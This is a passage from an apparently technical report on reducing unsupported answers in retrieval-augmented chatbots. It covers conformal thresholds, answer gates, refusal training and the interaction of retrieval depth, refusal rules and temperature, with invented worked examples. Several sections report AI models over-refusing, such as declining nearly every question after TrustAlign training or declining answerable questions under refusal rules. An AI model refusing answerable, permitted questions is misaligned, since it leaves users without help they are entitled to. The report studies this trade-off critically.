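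| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 2 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 4 | −2 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 removes two wrong answers and no right ones, so it helps at any penalty. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes one wrong answer and two right ones, which is worthwhile at a penalty of 4 but not at 1.

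All four rows are points on the same risk-coverage curve. Moving between them changes how cautious the chatbot is but doesn't make the check better at spotting errors. The chatbot will give fewer wrong answers at the same coverage only if the check ranks the answers better. Suppose the wrong answer that scored 0.86 is "13 weeks", and a better check gives it 0.35 because the passage covers other benefits. At 50% coverage, the number of wrong answers among the five given falls from one to zero. At 60% coverage, the chatbot still gives one wrong answer, because another wrong answer, which scored 0.66, moves up into sixth place.

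A builder should therefore compare two checks at the same coverage, and at the coverage the office actually needs.

### Gains at the same coverage

Joren and colleagues compared their combined score with the model's confidence alone. At the same coverage, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy among the answers given by 2% to 10% in most cases. On HotpotQA, Gemma gained the most when it answered only the questions with the highest scores, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts combined, Gemma gained nothing, and the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its confidence probably already predicted most of the errors. None of these comparisons tested selective generation against a well-worded refusal rule.

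Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, built a check that evaluates the passages as a set, which should help when an answer depends on two of them. A small trained model scores how far each passage supports or contradicts the proposed answer, and a logistic regression combines the scores. The researchers tested the check on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the evidence or altering the answer. The table compares the check with a simple average of the same model's scores.

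| Coverage | Unsupported answers, simple average | Unsupported answers, SURE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.9% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 36.0% |
| 70% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

The gain is large at 30% coverage but disappears at 70%, where no check could have done well. Judging by the figures, only about a third of the test answers appear to have had full support, so more than half of the answers given at 70% coverage must have lacked it.

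A more serious weakness is that Qiu and colleagues' check did poorly on HaluBench, a collection of longer and more natural answers. Its F1 score for finding unsafe answers, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.33. GPT-4o acting as a judge scored 0.74, although the check had beaten it on the artificial test. A check that learns from deliberately damaged evidence may miss the errors of a working chatbot, so an office should test any check on replies from its own system.

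A small model can check claims well. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that judge whether a text implies a claim with language models that rate each claim. The small models did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that works on test questions may not work on the next user's question. Conformal methods choose the threshold to limit the failure rate, if certain assumptions hold. The versions for chatbots usually break a reply into claims, score each one against the passages and delete those that score below the threshold. If no claims are left, the chatbot has in effect declined to answer.

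To set the threshold, the builder holds out some questions and marks every claim in the replies as supported or unsupported. For each reply, the program finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the unsupported claims. If the highest-scoring unsupported claim has a score of 0.62, the threshold for that reply is just above 0.62. If every claim has support, it is zero. The program sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

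⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the failure rate that the builder will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 questions and a tolerance of 5%, this is position 30, the strictest threshold in the set. With a tolerance of 10%, it is position 28.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the next question resembles the 30 held-out ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 31. The chosen threshold is too low only if the new question's threshold is the highest of the 31, so it works at least 30 times out of 31, or 96.8% of the time. With fewer than 19 held-out questions, even the strictest threshold can't guarantee 95%, and the chatbot would have to withhold everything to meet that target.

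Nothing in this argument requires the scores to be any good. A useless check can meet the target too, by deleting almost every claim.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how many claims remain after filtering. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of 60 questions. They used half of each set to fix the filter's threshold and the other half to test it, and repeated this with 100 different splits. At a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of responses contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. The guarantee held, but only 4% to 31% of claims remained, and only 10% to 51% of responses had any claims left.

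An empty response counts as a success because it contains nothing unsupported, so the guarantee limits bad responses as a share of all questions, not of the answers that users read. A carer who reads one of these answers may have far less protection than a "95% guarantee" suggests. Where the fewest responses survived (9.7%), the published ranges imply that between 29% and 43% of those still contained an unsupported claim. Where the most survived (51.4%), the implied figure was between 5% and 8%.

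The guarantee also assumes that the marking is correct. Rehman and Yeh had each model mark the claims in its own replies, so their results measure support by that model's marks, which may differ from a person's.

### What happens when users' questions change?

The counting argument works only if new questions are exchangeable with the held-out ones. That is, if someone shuffled the two groups together, no one could tell from the questions which group each came from.

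This assumption could easily fail at a benefits office. Suppose its chatbot gives a wrong answer to 2% of ordinary questions and 20% of questions about travel. If travel makes up 10% of the held-out questions, the overall failure rate is 3.8%, within a 5% limit. If travel rises to 40% of users' questions in the summer, the failure rate becomes 9.2%, even though the chatbot, documents and threshold haven't changed.

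Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when they changed the questions or added distractors. They had given the models reference text sufficient to answer the questions, so poor retrieval can't explain the failures. They conclude that the held-out data must closely match the conditions in which people will use the system.

Poor retrieval can also cause problems. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) applied a conformal threshold to the retrieved passages to keep only those likely to come from the right document. They set the threshold so that at least one passage should pass for about 90% of questions. The actual rate was close to 90% or higher on most of their 13 question sets, but only 61% and 76% on two sets of financial questions.

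On those two sets, the search often failed to put any right passage in its top ten. The threshold depends on the scores of the right passages that the search finds, so it doesn't account for the missing ones. Filtering the passages also lowered the share of answers that a language-model judge accepted, from 65% to 50% on one set and from 60% to 50% on the other. Geissler and colleagues recommend measuring how many passages pass before relying on the guarantee, which an office can do without generating any answers.

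An office can also reset the threshold with newly marked questions whenever its rates, documents or model change. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead studies a system that uses feedback during use to learn when to abstain. This feedback is incomplete because users can't report whether an answer they never saw was right.

### Gates that block a finished answer

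A gate lets the model write an answer and then decides whether the user sees it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared a gate with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and with a composite of the two. The gate calculates

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

where A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased one, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the passages. It blocks the answer if the deficit is above 0.55.

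The test had 50 questions, ten of them answerable. The other 40 had evidence that was missing, contradictory or related but insufficient, or came with pressure to answer confidently. The table shows the share of all 50 questions that each system either answered wrongly or answered when it should have declined.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction only | Gate only | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
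| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that getting close to zero errors required both mechanisms. The results for the two GPT-4o models contradict this, because the instruction alone reached zero errors and the gate added nothing. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, combining the two prevented one more error in 50. The instruction made each GPT-4o model decline one of the ten answerable questions, and the gate couldn't restore that answer because either mechanism could block a reply on its own.

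The gate alone did worst on the ten questions where two sources contradicted each other. For both GPT-4o models, it let through answers to seven of them because the model consistently repeated one source's answer. In these cases, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even at those minimums, the deficit is 0.54, just under the limit.

A second test had 100 questions and no passages. The instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo decline only 62 of them, while the gate blocked all 100. But a program can decline without a gate when it has no passages. The composite needs about 22 model calls per question.

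Setiawan's comparison with the model's memory is also a gate, and it withheld about half of the correct answers. A gate is more likely to improve the trade-off if it tests for the error itself. Hintsanen suggests adding a direct check for contradictions between sources, which would address the gate's worst failure.

### Training a model to decline

Developers who control a model's weights can train it to recognise when the retrieved passages don't contain enough to answer the question. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring replies more likely. They left the supporting passages in the prompt for half of the training examples and replaced them with distracting ones for the other half.

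The model earned 0.5 points for replying in the correct format and 1 more for correctly judging whether the passages were enough to answer the question. If they were, it could earn further points for quoting the evidence and answering correctly. If it misjudged the passages, it got no more than the 0.5 points, even if its answer was right.

The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers.

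| Method | QASPER: right if answerable | QASPER: declined if unanswerable | HotpotQA: right if answerable | HotpotQA: declined if unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Training on example replies | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| TrustAlign | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

On HotpotQA, GRACE did better than the prompt on both measures. On QASPER, it gave about 55 fewer right answers than the prompt but refused about 82 more unanswerable questions. TrustAlign, an earlier method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, made the model decline nearly every question on HotpotQA. Zhao and colleagues call this over-alignment.

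GRACE's results look better than they would in a benefits office, for two reasons. After judging the passages insufficient, the model may still answer from memory with a warning, and the researchers count that as declining. The results also vary by model. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, GRACE raised the share of right answers from 27.4% to 88.9%, but halved the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, from 89.2% to 44.6%.

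Training can also raise refusals without making the remaining answers more reliable. Joren and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, then repeated the training with "I don't know" as the answer to 400 questions that had insufficient context. This change raised refusals from 31.4% to 38.8%, but right answers fell from 29.2% to 25.0%. Of the questions the model answered, it got 57% wrong without the change and 59% wrong with it. Before either round of training, the model refused 53.6% of the questions and got 58% of the rest wrong.

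*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Ordinary training treats each example separately, so a model can learn to refuse without learning exactly when added evidence makes a question answerable.

Reinforcement learning has done better. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using the same five retrieved passages for each question. One of them, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is penalty scoring with a penalty of 1. CalibraRL also penalises confident errors more heavily and adjusts the reward for declining to each question. Declining earns about 0.44 points if the model's other attempts at the question produce one right answer and five wrong ones, but loses about 0.44 if they produce five right and one wrong.

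The table gives averages over three question sets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt only | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt only | 39.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
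| Qwen 2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

Switching from the prompt to TruthRL with Llama gave the clearest improvement. The model declined about as often as before, but right answers rose by about ten points and wrong answers fell by about the same amount. Switching Llama from TruthRL to CalibraRL removed about six points of wrong answers and six of right ones, so it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. With Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either the prompt or TruthRL.

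These are small, older models, and Zhang and colleagues marked answers against a reference, not the passages. The training didn't always carry over to new questions. A Llama model trained with CalibraRL on TriviaQA gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, while one trained on HotpotQA gave more right than wrong. An office would probably need thousands of examples from its own documents, since the main experiments used 10,000 for training. If it uses a commercial model whose weights it can't change, a check outside the model is more practical.

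## How do the three settings act together?

Retrieval depth, the refusal rule and temperature each change how much the other two matter, so the best value for one depends on the others. No published experiment seems to vary all three together, but the partial evidence supports choosing the model first, then improving retrieval, then setting the refusal rule, and adjusting the temperature last.

### Why one setting changes the effect of another

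A refusal rule makes the model decline more often when the retrieval depth (k) is small, because the retrieved passages are more likely to lack the evidence for an answerable question. If k is large, the model is more likely to mistake a related passage for the answer and so fail to refuse when it should, as in the earlier invented example.

Near misses can also prevent a program from refusing before it calls the model. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. It is meant to decline when no passage has a similarity score above 0.3. The lowest score the researchers saw was 0.505, so every search put six passages into the prompt and the rule never triggered a refusal.

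A larger k can even cause the refusal rule to be cut from the prompt. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) gave a small, old model two to five passages and told it to reply "NOT_FOUND" if they lacked the answer. From k = 3 to k = 5, the share of questions for which the search found the right source rose from 78% to 83%, but exact matches with the reference answer fell from 48% to 37%. The model could read only 512 tokens and prompts averaged 470 at k = 5, so the program may have cut off the end of some prompts, where the question and the instruction were.

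Temperature and the refusal rule should interact as well. Suppose that a reply can start in only two ways, with an answer or with a refusal, and that the answer's score is higher by m. The chance that the chatbot answers is then

P(answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m ÷ T))

A refusal rule works by lowering m. The table shows how often the chatbot answers one unanswerable question under three invented prompts.

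| Prompt | T = 1 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (m = 3) | 95% | almost 100% |
| Weak rule (m = 0.5) | 62% | 92% |
| Stronger rule (m = −0.5) | 38% | 8% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 cuts the number of unsupported answers the weak rule prevents from 33 in 100 to eight, but raises the number the stronger rule prevents from 57 to 92. The same change in temperature has its largest effect on the answer rate, about 31 percentage points, when m is about 0.6 or −0.6. The effect is only five points at m = 3, and there is none at m = 0.

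How much this matters depends on how often a model is nearly undecided, which may be rare. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, although every statement was either true or false, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. When the researchers removed the option, the models got about 66% of those questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. The refusals persisted when the researchers repeated the questions, and changing the temperature made little difference. If most of the models had been nearly undecided, repetition and temperature should have affected the results more. However, logic questions without retrieval are a poor substitute for near misses in a document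 collection.

Greater retrieval depth can also make temperature matter more. If an extra passage with the 13-week rule cuts the gap between the scores of "4" and "13" from 10 to 1, drawing "13" at a temperature of 1 goes from very unlikely to a real risk.

### Damaged passages at different temperatures

In *TempPerturb-Eval*, Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025) tested how temperature and damaged evidence act together. They used 600 questions from HotpotQA. Half were "bridge" questions, in which the model has to identify one thing before it can find out about another, and half asked for a comparison. The undamaged prompts contained the sentences that support the answer. The researchers damaged one of these sentences, or two if there were four, by replacing it with an irrelevant sentence from the same article, deleting it, or masking the names in it.

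The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek's reasoning model, deepseek-reasoner. Each answered every question three times under each condition. There were 440 combinations of model, temperature, evidence and question type, which works out to 11 temperatures, the highest being 2.0.

Damaged evidence lowered scores more at high temperatures than at low ones, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that temperature amplifies the effect of bad passages. The GPT models' scores were steady up to a temperature of about 1.4 and then fell sharply, while the Llama models' scores fell more gradually, starting at about 0.6. At 2.0, replies to damaged prompts often contained code fragments, random tokens and a mixture of languages. For GPT-4o at that temperature, replacing or deleting a sentence did more harm than masking names.

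The scores come from BERTScore, however, which compares the meaning of the words in a reply and a reference answer, so they don't measure confabulation. A reply that gives a carer "13 weeks" instead of "four weeks" closely resembles the right one, while a proper refusal looks quite different. When the researchers deleted or replaced a sentence, models often replied that the document didn't provide the information. A benefits office would want that reply, but it lowers the BERTScore.

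The amplification also occurs mostly at temperatures that a builder of a factual chatbot would avoid. Between 0 and 1, the GPT models hardly changed. The Llama result is more relevant. However, Farinas and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, which is between the two Llamas in size, at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no clear trend. Their test had only 43 questions, so it could have missed a gradual decline.

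Deepseek-reasoner's scores were almost the same at every temperature, and Zhou and colleagues recommend it for applications that need consistent performance across temperatures. A simpler explanation is that the model accepts a temperature setting without an error but ignores it, according to DeepSeek's documentation. If the researchers used DeepSeek's own service, as their link to its documentation suggests, they tested one temperature 11 times. They also report that this model's scores varied slightly more at 2.0. That difference would then be due to chance, and equally small differences for the other models could be too. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the newer V4 models still ignore the setting when reasoning is switched on.

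### The missing experiment

Several other experiments come close to testing the three settings together. *RAG-NIMBF* (2026) compares models, prompt templates and ways of splitting documents, but keeps k at 12. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) covers temperature and k, but tunes them in separate steps, which can't reveal an interaction between them. It did find an interaction between k and passage length. Raising k always improved the results with a chunk size of 500, but made three of the systems worse with a chunk size of 1,000. An office that changes how it splits documents should therefore choose k again.

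Larger experiments on other parts of the process show the risk of adding up separate improvements. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 167 combinations of choices at eight stages, such as the embedding model and the reranker. Based on the three best separate improvements to retrieval, the expected combined gain in ranking quality was 47%, but a system with all three gained only 17%. For faithfulness, the expected gain from separate improvements was 28% and the best system gained 32%, but some of that gain was probably luck, because the system was the best of many.

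In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) tested all 16 on/off combinations of four features, with k fixed at 8. One feature checked each finished answer for missing parts and searched again if it found any. Another retrieved whole sections by their headings. The check raised quality by 0.51 points on a five-point scale without section retrieval, but by only 0.27 points with it. The two features may fill some of the same gaps, but this interaction was the largest of 11 and could be due to chance.

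The same kind of design would work for the three settings. It could use temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, retrieval depths of 3, 10 and 20, and three prompts: one with no rule, one that says to use only the context, and one that explicitly says to decline when the context lacks the answer. The researchers would ask 300 answerable questions, then ask them again after removing the supporting passages from the collection. They would run an ordinary search each time, so the prompts would include related passages that don't contain the answer, as they do in a working chatbot. Collecting five replies to both versions of each question under all 27 combinations would give 81,000 replies per model, about as many as Zhou and colleagues collected. Markers would record separately whether each reply is supported, true, a refusal or a hedge. The experiment would need models that still let users set the temperature.

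The interaction between two settings is the difference between one setting's effects at two values of the other. Suppose that the explicit rule lowers the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 60% to 10% at k = 3, and from 70% to 40% at k = 10. The rule lowers the rate by 50 points at k = 3 and 30 points at k = 10, so the interaction is 20 points. With 300 questions in each condition, the margin of error on that figure is about 10 points if the four rates are independent. Using the same questions in every condition would probably narrow the margin. Otherwise, halving it would take four times as many questions, which helps explain why researchers rarely measure interactions well.

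### How large are the separate effects?

The table compares the effects of changing the model and each setting. The measures differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Change | Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of 35 models | Roig | Lowest fabrication rate, 32,000 tokens | 78% to 1% |
| Worst to best of seven models | Farinas and colleagues | Quality score out of 2 | 1.17 to 1.83 |
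| k from 3 to 5 | Muthyam | Exact matches | 48% to 37% |
| Adding an explicit refusal rule | Setiawan | Misleading prompts answered | 58% to 42% |
| Adding an explicit refusal rule | Setiawan | Questions answered with good evidence | 92% to 79% |
| Worst to best temperature | Roig | Overall accuracy | Typically 2 points |
| Worst to best temperature | Farinas and colleagues | Groundedness and correctness, each out of 2 | About 0.08 |

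The model rows exaggerate what most offices could gain because they include very weak models. Leaving out the smallest model shrinks the range in the test by Farinas and colleagues from 0.66 to 0.25, which is still three times the range for temperature.

The effect of temperature also depends on the model. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 0.5 across 84 combinations of model, task and source. F1 scores fell by a median of 0.02. Scores for Mistral 7B, a small model, typically fell by 0.12, while those for Claude 3 Haiku improved very slightly. The researchers ran each combination only once, so part of the variation is chance.

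### An order for setting up a chatbot

An office needs a test set before it can compare configurations. It should set some of the questions aside for a final check, because the best of many configurations on one set of questions will usually do slightly worse on another.

The model comes next because it has the largest effect and changes how the other settings work. In Setiawan's tests, the same refusal rule made one model decline far more well-supported questions than the others did. A strong model may also save work on retrieval, since Levy and colleagues found that a stronger model helped their simplest system far more than their most elaborate one.

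An office should test the exact version of the model it will run. Human markers gave JAMN Bot's compressed model 1.24 out of 2 for correctness and gave a full-precision version on another company's servers 1.43. A language-model judge gave them 1.44 and 1.48, so an office relying on the judge alone would have missed most of the difference.

Retrieval should be set before the refusal rule, because a rule that seems strict enough with a poor search may fail with a better one, as happened with the small Gemma model in Mala and colleagues' test. The answers still need testing even when retrieval is good, because retrieval quality and the faithfulness of the answers were essentially unrelated across Levy and colleagues' systems. Their leading system on 5,000 documents also ranked relevant documents less well than another system did on 25,000 or more, so an office with a growing collection should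 repeat its comparison.

The office can then compare refusal rules, or a gate that checks finished answers. Because the rule and k interact, it should test each promising rule at the chosen k, one lower value and one higher value.

Temperature is the last setting to tune, if the model accepts one. Before comparing values, the office should ask one open-ended question 20 times at 0 and 20 times at 1 to check that the setting works. If the replies vary just as much at both, the setting probably has no effect.

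### A tuning run with four configurations

Suppose the benefits office has 500 test questions, 100 of them unanswerable. It has chosen a model and improved its search, and now compares k = 3 with k = 10, each with and without an explicit refusal rule. The last two columns give the penalty scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point or 4 points. All the counts are invented.

| Configuration | Right | Wrong, answerable | Wrong, unanswerable | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
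|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3, no rule | 280 | 60 | 50 | 78% | 28% | 170 | −160 |
| k = 3, rule | 260 | 20 | 8 | 58% | 10% | 232 | 148 |
| k = 10, no rule | 335 | 50 | 70 | 91% | 26% | 215 | −145 |
| k = 10, rule | 320 | 30 | 35 | 77% | 17% | 255 | 60 |

With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, which might suit questions about opening hours, k = 10 with the rule scores highest. k = 3 with the rule scores highest when the penalty is 4, which suits questions where a mistake could lose a carer money. Moving from k = 3 to k = 10 with the rule adds 60 right answers and 37 wrong ones, so k = 3 scores higher once the penalty exceeds 60 ÷ 37, or about 1.6.

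At a penalty of 4, testing one change at a time would have misled the office. Starting from k = 3 with no rule, raising k adds 15 points and adding the rule adds 308. The office might therefore make both changes and expect a score of 163. It would get 60, which is 88 points lower than with the rule alone, because the extra near misses make the rule less effective.

The choice also depends on what share of users' questions are unanswerable. Of the two configurations with the rule, k = 3 is better when that share exceeds about 4% at a penalty of 4, or about 32% at a penalty of 1.

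If we treat the results for the two configurations as independent, the 88-point difference at a penalty of 4 has a standard error of about 45 points, so it is probably real. The 23-point difference at a penalty of 1 has a standard error of about 21 points, so it could easily be chance. More test questions would be worthwhile before the office chooses a configuration for that penalty.

Suppose the office settles on a penalty of 4 and k = 3 with the refusal rule. It then tries temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and gets 27, 28 and 30 wrong answers. Those differences are too small to mean anything, so it keeps 0.2. It then examines the 120 answerable questions that the chatbot declined, first checking whether the search found the right passage for each.
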